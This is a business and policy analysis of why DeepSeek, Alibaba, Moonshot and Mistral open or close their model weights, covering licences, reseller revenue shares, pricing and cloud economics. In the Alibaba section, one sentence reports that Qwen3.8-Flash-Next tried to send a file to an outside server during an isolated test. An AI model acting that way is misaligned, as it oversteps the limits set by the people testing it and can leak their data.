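The new investors don't hold enough shares to force a change in the policy. It depends on Liang, much as Nvidia's depends on Jensen Huang, and Liang has more control over his company. Beijing could order him to change it without owning any shares. At a conference in July, leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but the report casts doubt on whether the consensus for openness will last.

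DeepSeek has never had a large lead over its competitors, which would be the hardest test of Liang's commitment to openness. He told investors that its strongest model would "most likely" stay open, and that DeepSeek would not publish a weak model while keeping a better one private, according to the Chinese outlet Phoenix Finance. But he also described openness as the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. He argued that small start-ups lack the resources to exploit what it publishes and that big companies are too badly organised. That argument may stop applying as DeepSeek, now worth more than $90 billion, grows.

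Liang also wants the next generation of models to help with DeepSeek's own research, and according to a collection of his remarks from the meeting, he puts that use ahead of customers' needs. DeepSeek loses some sales at most by publishing a chatbot, but if a model made its research much faster, publishing that model would give every competitor with enough chips the same advantage. Liang would then have to decide whether he still thinks secrecy is a weak defence.

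## Alibaba: open models and a closed flagship

Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but unlike DeepSeek it also runs a large cloud division, so it can earn money when people rent its computers to run its free models. It has published its Qwen models since 2023, and people download them more often than any other developer's. In August 2026 it published a version of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but when it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, in November, it did not release the weights.

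### From a free download to a cloud bill

Like Amazon, Alibaba wants free models to raise demand for the computing it rents out. A programmer might download a small Qwen model, try it on a laptop and build a product around it. If the product succeeds, one computer can no longer serve all its users, or the small model can't do what they ask. The programmer then has to buy a lot of hardware or pay someone to host a model, and Alibaba hopes to be the host.

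Alibaba makes that step easy. On the download page for the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen recommends using the model through an API and points to Alibaba's own service, Qwen Cloud. A program written for a downloaded copy works with Qwen Cloud after a few small changes, such as a new web address and access key. But moving to another company that hosts the same model is just as easy.

eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) describes the small models as a way to acquire customers, and predicts that any really successful business will end up paying Alibaba for the large one. That goes too far. The licence for Qwen3.8-Max requires a separate agreement only from large companies that sell access to the model or sell AI assistants for coding and office work. A bank can run it internally for nothing.

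Alibaba also sells hosting for its small models. On 4 December 2026 it published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which fits on a single graphics card. 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026) reports that Alibaba began offering a hosted version at the same time, running on chips designed by its T-Head unit.

### Evidence in Alibaba's results

In the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, Alibaba's AI cloud and computing division took in 60.97 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion), 53% more than a year earlier, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). AI-related products made up 17.9 billion yuan (29%) of that, and their sales had at least doubled year on year for the thirteenth quarter in a row. Revenue from outside customers rose 64%. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba credits this largely to growing use of its AI products.

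Alibaba counts its AI laboratory and applications separately from its cloud division. They brought in 4.44 billion yuan, about a fourteenth as much as the cloud division, so the company has much more to gain from selling computing than from selling AI applications.

None of these figures separates customers who came to Alibaba because of a free Qwen model from those who would have come anyway. A company might rent Alibaba's chips to run a DeepSeek model or train its own, or pay to use one of the closed Max models. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, listed chips, servers, cloud software, models and agents together, without singling out open models. No one can tell how well the strategy works until Alibaba discloses how many paying customers started with a download.

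Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, suggests that downloads don't turn into hosted use very readily. Eight of its ten most-used models in early August were Chinese. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, names seven companies behind those models, but not Alibaba. The list may be incomplete, and OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, but one would expect the world's most-downloaded model family to appear there.

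The cloud business is also expensive. Alibaba had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in the quarter, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure, the business news outlet 第一财经 reported. The company can afford this because its shopping business is profitable, but it has good reason to want the new data centres fully used.

### Which Qwen models were open

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed, although it had opened those of the model's immediate predecessor in August. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, but Max models before the August release were also closed. On its page for that release, Qwen describes the model as the first Max model it has published.

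| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.5 family | Early 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Before August 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, in a reduced version |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
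| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open |

Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, a model with about a trillion parameters, only through its own service, and the launch post included sample code for accessing it (Qwen, 2025). *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a DeepLearning.AI analysis, noted that this later model's weights were also closed.

The mistake is understandable, because Alibaba's flagship hasn't always been a Max model. When Alibaba published Qwen3-235B, it was the company's best language model, better than the closed Qwen2.5-Max, so for some months in 2025 Alibaba's flagship was open. Alibaba then trained a much larger model and kept it closed.

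The Qwen team lost several of its leaders in early 2026. The team's technical lead, Lin Junyang, abruptly resigned soon after the release of Qwen3.5, and the Chinese news site 36Kr reported that four colleagues followed him. Lin had said in January that the team was "stretched thin" and that meeting its delivery commitments took up most of its resources. Alibaba responded by having senior managers supervise Qwen more closely and promising more investment.

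These departures don't explain the closed flagship, because Alibaba kept its Max models closed while Lin was in charge and first published one after he left. Closer supervision may have made commercial interests matter more in each decision, which could have favoured either opening a model or keeping it closed.

### The Qwen3.8-Max weights and their licence

Moonshot made its open model Kimi K3 available in July. Days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai. It launched the model in early August and promised to publish the weights the following week, Zhang reported.

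Alibaba had published the weights on Hugging Face by the middle of the month, along with those of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The large model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and the full files take up about 4.89 terabytes according to Vercel's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI analysis, reported that the hosted version scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, second among open-weight models behind Kimi K3 at 60.

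Alibaba opened its flagship, but customers still had several reasons to pay for the version hosted on Qwen Cloud. The downloadable version reads only text, while the hosted one also accepts images and video. The downloadable version also can't answer without first writing out its reasoning, and by default it handles about 262,000 tokens at once, compared with a million for the hosted one.

Alibaba's early licences restricted only the very largest users. Both Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, from 2023, and its 2024 licence for Qwen required permission for a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users. Alibaba also released many models under Apache 2.0, including Qwen3.8-27B.

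Alibaba wrote a custom licence for Qwen3.8-Max. The licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A company that resells access to the model, or sells an AI assistant for coding or office work, needs a separate licence from Alibaba if its revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months.

Later in August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, under stricter terms. The Qwen Community License 1.0 applies the same rule to resellers and work assistants but has no revenue threshold, so even a two-person start-up needs Alibaba's permission to sell access to the model. The licence's definition of an "AI Work Assistant" names two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. So Alibaba wants to protect both its applications and its hosting from competitors.

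### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, like its predecessor, but uses only 71 billion for each token. 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, summarised the launch post and found no mention of publishing the weights. In the post, Alibaba promised to release smaller models from the same generation openly. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported the same plan, and Alibaba released the first of these models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, 18 days later. Alibaba has neither promised nor ruled out opening Max later.

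Since the launch post gives no reason for withholding the weights, outsiders have to infer one. Competition from resellers seems the most likely. When Alibaba publishes a large model, other clouds can host it, and Alibaba keeps only part of the business. When it withholds the model, it gets every customer who wants that model, but some customers will choose a different one. If Alibaba's share of the hosting for an open flagship is *s*, and a fraction *q* of customers would leave because the model is closed, then closing it increases Alibaba's hosting business when

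*1 − q > s*

If Alibaba would win 40% of the hosting for an open Qwen4-Max, it would gain by closing the model unless more than 60% of the customers left. If resellers paid Alibaba for their separate licences, an open release would be more attractive and the 60% threshold would be somewhat lower.

The sequence of licences supports this explanation. In about three months, Alibaba went from requiring large resellers to ask permission, to requiring all resellers to ask, to keeping its newest large model off their servers. Over the same period, it kept publishing models of around 30 billion parameters under Apache 2.0. Many people can run those on their own machines, while Flash-Next and the Max models usually need a host, so Alibaba has much less hosting revenue to lose by releasing the smaller models.

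Alibaba doesn't seem to have closed Qwen4-Max in order to raise its price. The model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. It also needs fewer tokens for the same work, so the average cost per task on Alibaba's internal test of office tasks fell from $4.43 to $1.67. At those costs, Alibaba has to handle 2.7 times as many tasks to earn the same revenue. If it had published the weights, rival clouds could have offered the same model and taken much of the extra volume.

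Alibaba might also have thought Qwen4-Max was too good to give away, though its own results are mixed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) relayed Alibaba's statement that the model outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max came first in four of the 16 benchmarks in the launch post. Customers who want an open model can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which limits what Alibaba can charge for Qwen4-Max, whether or not it releases the weights.

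The case for a safety motive is weaker. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's hacking skills, kept data for defensive work, and added training to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. These measures would have made an open release safer, and the launch post doesn't connect them with the decision to withhold the weights. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere had reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a Beijing server while running in an isolated test environment. The incident could have made Alibaba more cautious about open releases, but the company published another model in December. And since Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, withholding a model of similar ability does little to limit what criminals can do.

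Competition is enough to explain why Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3 had just taken the attention of open-model users, and because K3 was free and better, Alibaba had fewer sales to lose by publishing. Some people suggested in July that Beijing had pushed for the release, but this is speculation, and it would be odd for officials to insist on an open flagship in August and accept a closed one in November. Officials have held meetings about export limits on AI, so they could conceivably have pushed Alibaba to keep the later model closed, but an order against open flagships would be hard to reconcile with Moonshot's and DeepSeek's continued releases.

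### What users lose without the largest model

They lose very little, judging by downloads. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that people downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face about 2.045 billion times in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The article came out on 16 August, days after Alibaba first published a Max model, so Qwen became the most downloaded open family almost entirely through its smaller models.

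Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because an automated system can fetch the same file hundreds of times. Counts of derivatives, the modified versions that other developers publish, are probably more informative. Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen thus had 1.8 times as many derivatives as Google, but nearly five times as many downloads. Most of these derivatives presumably come from small models too, since few people can afford to fine-tune one with trillions of parameters.

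The small models are also improving quickly. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on the current Artificial Analysis index, 5 points more than Qwen3.8-27B, and a compressed version runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) adds that the model accepts images and video, which the open version of Qwen3.8-Max does not.

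By a rough calculation, it comes within about 4 points of the August flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. On the index used in August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, Qwen3.8-Max 58 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 60. On December's version, Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 and GLM-5.3 scores 32, so Qwen3.8-Max would probably score about 29. If so, a model that runs on one graphics card is now close to one that needed a cluster in August. Qwen3.8-Max would also still be Alibaba's best open-weight model, which would make Alibaba's position among open developers stronger than the score of its 27-billion-parameter model suggests.

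Closing the flagship most hurts people who need a model of the largest size and can't use Alibaba's service. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted that most users would benefit from the open flagship indirectly, as hosting companies competed on price and some offered not to store customers' data. With Qwen4-Max, customers have to accept Alibaba's prices and privacy terms or use another developer's model.

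Other AI developers lose a starting point for their own models. Before post-training, Qwen4-Max predicted text better than the base models of Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 in all four subject areas that Alibaba tested, 박 reports. If these internal tests are right, Alibaba has withheld the best base model built by any of the Chinese open developers. A company with good post-training methods might have turned it into a better model than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

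Those developers can still learn from the design. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) described Flash-Next as a preview of the architecture Alibaba intended to use for Qwen4, and Flash-Next's weights have been public since August. Parts of the design may have come from open research. 박 noticed that two of Qwen4-Max's new components resemble published work, one of them DeepSeek's, but Alibaba didn't cite that work and hasn't released enough detail to show whether it drew on it. A competitor building an equivalent of Qwen4-Max could copy much of its architecture, but would still have to pay to train a 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

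## Moonshot: open weights and a share of resellers' revenue

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, publishes the best open-weight models and has no other business to support them. It pays for training with money from investors and from customers who use its Kimi models. But any company with enough chips can download the weights and sell the same model without paying to train it. In July 2026 Moonshot started asking those companies for a share of their sales.

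### Investors and customers

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects. Few Americans had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were cheap and good at coding. Early users included Cursor, which makes programming tools and used Kimi to build its own model, and the delivery company DoorDash, which gave simpler work to Kimi K2.6 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Moonshot didn't necessarily earn anything from this, because users could run a downloaded copy or pay another host.

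Moonshot's revenue has nevertheless grown very fast. Its annual recurring revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), and $200 million by May. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts it at $300 million in June and over $1 billion in August, and adds that it could pass $2 billion by the end of the year. Most of the revenue comes from outside China.

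Moonshot launched Kimi K3 between the June and August figures, which probably explains most of the jump. Other companies could host K3 from 27 July, but resellers didn't stop Moonshot's growth, at least in the first few weeks.

Investors valued the company at over $20 billion in May, when it raised $2 billion. In July it raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion (ChinaTechNews, *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, 2026; the headline valuation is in Singapore dollars). By October the valuation was about $50 billion, and Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Kitson, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, 2026). The listing might raise $5 billion, although Chinese data-security investigations could delay it.

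That valuation is about 50 times the annualised revenue in August. The investors, who include Alibaba and Tencent, are paying for sales Moonshot doesn't have yet, some of which currently go to resellers.

### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has changed its prices, its licence and the timing of its releases since Kimi K2. Prices in the table are per million tokens on Moonshot's own service at launch.

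| Model | Service opened | Weights published | Input | Output | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | At launch | $0.60 | $2.50 | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | $3 | $15 | Kimi K3 License |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | $2 | $10 | Its own named licence |

Moonshot released K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". Resellers owed Moonshot nothing, and ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* still classes the licence as permissive. Moonshot kept the condition for K3 and added another for resellers. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared the two licences and credited Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" instead of open-source.

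Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Huxiu reports that Moonshot did not repeat the expensive first stage of training, but that the model's score on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index rose from about 44 to 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead, with 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The gap is much larger on the version of the index in use in December.

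Before publishing the model, Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next morning.

### The terms of the K3 licence

Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, includes the full licence, which lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune, share and sell the model free of charge. Moonshot only requires users to obey the law, while Meta and Amazon list forbidden uses for their models.

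The main exception concerns "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as giving others access to a model that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Alibaba, Meta and Amazon have since written similar clauses, some with different thresholds.

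The clause covers more than reselling K3. Any large group that sells access to a language model, even one other than K3, needs the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose". Google sells access to Gemini, so it would apparently need Moonshot's permission to put K3 inside a paid photo editor. A supermarket chain of the same size could build K3 into its shopping app without that permission, because it doesn't sell access to models.

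The separate attribution rule has the same thresholds as K2's. It counts the users and revenue of a single product, not of the whole group, and its revenue threshold of $20 million a month is twelve times the other rule's $20 million a year.

Neither rule applies to internal use, or to customers who use K3 through Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners". A company with a very popular product can therefore avoid displaying the Kimi name by buying from a certified host. Hosts also benefit from signing with Moonshot because they can offer large customers this exemption.

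| User of Kimi K3 | Agreement with Moonshot | Must display "Kimi K3" |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital running it for its own staff | No | No |
| Start-up with $5 million in revenue selling API access | No | No |
| Hosting company with $100 million in revenue selling API access | Yes | Only if the service passes the product thresholds |
| Shopping app with 150 million monthly users, running its own copy | No, unless the group also sells model access | Yes |
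| The same app, buying from a certified host | No | No |

The licence doesn't set a price. Each reseller has to negotiate one.

### Twelve days without competitors

Moonshot published K2's weights at launch but sold access to K3 for 11 days, and to K3.1 Pro for 12, before publishing their weights. When K3.1 Pro came out, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed only Moonshot as a seller, with a standard version and a faster one at twice the price.

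The delay probably earns a modest amount. A company with $1 billion to $2 billion in annual revenue takes in $33 million to $66 million over 12 days, most of which would have come anyway from subscribers and customers who prefer to buy directly. If a quarter of it would otherwise have gone to resellers, the delay earns $8 million to $16 million in extra sales per model.

Those days are worth more to Moonshot than an ordinary fortnight because programmers try a new model when people are talking about it, and those who open an account with Moonshot may stay after other hosts appear. Moonshot can also use the time to sign up resellers. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already selling the model on OpenRouter, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price.

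But a company needs enough chips to benefit from being the only seller. According to Interconnected, Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups in the rush after K3's launch, so it turned away some of the customers the delay was supposed to bring.

The delay makes little difference to users. K3 was Moonshot's best model for 99 days and was exclusive for only 11 of them. An 11-day wait adds little to the gap of at least four months between open and closed models.

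### Negotiations with the clouds

Few customers can run a model as large as K3 themselves, so most large companies will rent it from a cloud provider. Reuters reported on 26 August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 (*China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides still had to settle how to split the revenue, who could see which data, and how to audit the number of tokens sold.

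Auditing is difficult because the reseller counts the tokens. If a cloud company reports 8 trillion tokens after selling 10 trillion, Moonshot loses a fifth of what it is owed and may never notice. Moonshot could ask for access to the host's records, but those might reveal customer information, which an American cloud company has obvious reasons not to share with a Chinese supplier.

None of the three companies appears to have announced an agreement by early December. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, said in July that it had a revenue-sharing deal but did not disclose the split. Reuters' sources said that some smaller cloud platforms had signed too, but did not name them. Together AI, an American host, has announced a "strategic partnership" to serve Kimi models. The partnership may or may not give Moonshot a share of Together AI's sales.

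Microsoft's customers can already use K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that the hosting company Fireworks AI was selling the model through Microsoft's platform. Microsoft handles the billing and Fireworks runs the model. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, describes the service as "a Non-Microsoft Product" and states that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. The K3 licence exempts companies that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else, so Microsoft may not need its own agreement. This weakens Moonshot's position in the talks, although Fireworks may be paying Moonshot a share of its revenue.

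A contract also creates a political risk, which Interconnected sums up as "With revenue comes regulability." The US government may not be able to stop an American company from using model weights it has downloaded, but it could forbid payments to a blacklisted company. The US Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot.

### Moonshot's prices

K3's output price was six times K2's. Much of the increase reflects K3's size. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, up from K2's 32 billion, which roughly triples the computation per token. The rest probably reflects what customers would pay for a model close to the best closed ones. At launch, K3 cost far more than other Chinese models (DeepSeek charged $0.87 for the same amount of output from V4) but far less than Claude Fable 5, which cost $50.

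Moonshot cut its prices by a third with K3.1 Pro. The new model costs $10 per million output tokens, four times as much as K2, and uses about three times the computation. It is still expensive by Chinese standards. Huxiu calculated that a million tokens of input and a million of output cost $12 from Moonshot, compared with $0.75 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak times.

Resellers may have contributed to the cut. By 5 October, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 offers of K3, with prices as low as $0.65 for input and $9 for output, compared with Moonshot's $3 and $15. In November another host, DeepInfra (2026), was selling K3 for about 5% less than Moonshot's list price, or $2.19 per million tokens for a typical mix. If DeepInfra paid Moonshot the full 30%, it would have about $1.53 of that left for chips, electricity and profit.

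The payment also protects Moonshot's own sales. A reseller that spends $7 on computing has to charge at least $10 to cover that cost and Moonshot's 30% share of revenue. Moonshot doesn't pay the share, so with the same computing costs it could profit at any price above $7. The heavy discounts in October suggest that some hosts had much lower costs, paid Moonshot less than 30%, or paid nothing.

### When an open release pays

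Let *R* be the resellers' yearly sales of a model and *s* the share that Moonshot collects. An open release brings Moonshot some new custom, *A*, from people who try the model elsewhere or hear about it and then buy from Moonshot. It also costs Moonshot some sales, *L*, to customers who would have bought from it if nobody else had offered the model. Moonshot has to pay for chips to serve its own customers and keeps only a fraction *g* of those sales as profit, while a reseller's payment is nearly all profit. Publishing the weights pays if

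*s × R + g × A > g × L*

This example uses made-up numbers. Resellers sell $500 million a year, of which $300 million would otherwise have gone to Moonshot. Releasing open weights brings Moonshot $200 million in new sales, and Moonshot keeps half of its own sales as profit.

| Share collected from resellers | Payments received | Profit on new custom | Profit lost to resellers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
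| 30% | $150 million | $100 million | $150 million | $100 million gain |
| 10% | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million | No gain or loss |
| Nothing | $0 | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million loss |

In this example, Moonshot needs to collect only a third of what it asked for. If resellers host the model and refuse to pay, Moonshot would be better off keeping the weights private.

Resellers could also refuse by not hosting the model, as a cautious American cloud company might. Moonshot then keeps the customers it would have lost to them, except those who choose another model, but fewer people discover Kimi. If new business falls by half, to $100 million, Moonshot still makes $50 million more than it would with a closed model. Hosts that don't pay are therefore a bigger risk to Moonshot than companies that don't host Kimi.

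The shortage of chips strengthens the case for openness. If Moonshot can sell all its computing whether the model is open or closed, its own sales are the same either way, so *A* equals *L* and any payment from a reseller is a gain. Moonshot has been close to this position. In March some business customers were offering to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computing, according to CnTechPost. A closed model would probably let Moonshot charge more for the same chips, so openness could still lose it some revenue.

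### What happened to the database companies

Database companies had the same problem before AI developers did. MongoDB gave its database away, and cloud companies could rent it out without paying. In October 2018 MongoDB adopted a new licence, the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code of everything used to run that service, including the backup and management software. No large cloud company wanted to do that, so they had to negotiate with MongoDB or stop offering new versions.

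Amazon did neither, and in January 2019 it launched DocumentDB, its own database that accepts commands written for MongoDB. Alibaba's cloud division signed an agreement with MongoDB later that year. Some distributors of free software dropped MongoDB's database because they no longer considered it open-source, but the company's annual revenue rose from about $270 million in the year of the change to about $2 billion six years later. Around 70% of the later figure came from Atlas, its own hosted service. Atlas was already growing quickly before the change, so the licence doesn't explain all of the growth. The licence mainly helped by keeping cloud providers from selling the same product, and payments from resellers were a much smaller part of the business.

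Two other companies had a harder time. Elastic, which makes a search database, restricted its licence in 2021, and Amazon built OpenSearch from the last free version. When Redis, another database company, restricted its licence in 2024, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a free copy called Valkey within weeks. Both companies later offered an open-source licence again, but by then the cloud providers had their own versions.

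Cloud companies would find it much harder to copy Moonshot in this way. They can still host Kimi K2 models without paying, and those copies will keep working after Moonshot retires the K2 series from its own service, which is expected by the end of December according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). But to make K2 as good as K3.1 Pro, a cloud company would need the researchers and chips of a leading AI laboratory, whereas a few dozen engineers can keep a database competitive for years.

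Amazon responded to MongoDB by building its own database, and it now has its own open model, Ergo. Ergo is weaker than K3.1 Pro, but many customers may find it good enough. They can also leave Kimi with few changes, whereas a company that leaves MongoDB has to move all its data and rewrite parts of its software. Moonshot can therefore charge resellers only as long as its models are clearly better than the free alternatives, including DeepSeek's.

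### More durable, or a step towards closing

The K3 licence probably makes Moonshot more likely to keep releasing open weights for now. It lets Moonshot earn something when other companies sell Kimi. Otherwise, resellers would earn more from each successful model while Moonshot paid for all the training. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on schedule, three months after K3's. Closing the model would also make little sense, because Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants to buy.

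Alibaba, by contrast, went from a reseller clause to a closed flagship in about three months. But Alibaba owns a large cloud, so it can serve the customers it takes back from resellers. Moonshot would be in a similar position if it used the money from a stock market listing to secure a lot more computing. It could then make the sales it now loses to resellers, so it would need substantial payments from them to justify publishing its weights. Huxiu reports that Moonshot also plans to make its next flagship larger, which will raise the cost of training.

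If too few resellers pay, Moonshot can wait longer before publishing its weights rather than close its models entirely. At its recent pace of releases, a three-month delay would keep each flagship exclusive for nearly the whole time it was Moonshot's best model. The company could still call its models open-weight, but the version people could download would usually be one generation old.

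## Startups that switch between open and closed releases

Moonshot started with a closed model, then released open ones because few people had noticed it. Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax, Reflection and Thinking Machines have also switched between open and closed releases, some of them more than once. Most of what these five companies have done since Mistral's first year doesn't fit the common account that such startups give models away while they need attention and stop once they have paying customers. Mistral's first year does fit it well.

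### Mistral's changing licences

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. The company has changed its terms with almost every major release.

| Model | Release | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
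| Codestral | May 2024 | No use in products |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Research only, commercial licence for sale |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2026 | Modified MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Free except for companies that host models |

Mistral launched its first closed flagship model on the day it announced a partnership with Microsoft. The company ranked the model second to GPT-4 among those sold through an API. The best free models at the time, including Mistral's own, were much weaker, so customers had a reason to pay for the closed one.

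Mistral then tried to both publish weights and charge for them. In May 2024 it introduced a licence that let people download Codestral, a programming model, but not build a product with it. The announcement (Mistral, 2024) began, "Since day one, we have advocated for openness in AI." By 2025 Mistral's *Model weights* page listed most of the small models under Apache 2.0 and Mistral Large under a research licence, with commercial rights for sale to businesses.

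eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* reported that Mistral returned to fully permissive terms for a flagship with Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model. Contrary to what the common account would predict, Mistral did this when it had more money and more customers than in 2024. By then DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were giving away very strong models, so a business that had to pay for Mistral's weights could download theirs instead.

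Mistral still wanted large companies to pay for some models. According to ConductAtlas, it released Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence. A modified licence that Mistral posted on Hugging Face gives no rights to companies that made more than $20 million in revenue in the preceding month. These companies must buy a licence or use Mistral's hosted service.

### Large 4 and its terms

Mistral opened a preview service for Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, reported that developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities were to test the model in between. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the extra training had raised its score on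 Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test, from 28% to 41%. The downloadable model was therefore better than the one preview customers had first used.

Mistral called its model the best open-weight model for coding. It led Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by one point on Terminal-Bench but lost the lead six days later, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 67%. Mistral's model is 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the general Artificial Analysis index.

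The licence is the clearest sign of where Mistral now expects to make money. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that anyone may use, change and pass on the model, but a company running a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate licence for any commercial use. The clause resembles Moonshot's but has no revenue threshold. A hosting start-up with $5 million in revenue could sell Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, but would need Mistral's permission to sell Large 4. Mistral's licence exempts products that use the model for fixed functions, but doesn't define how freely customers can write their own prompts before a product counts as hosting.

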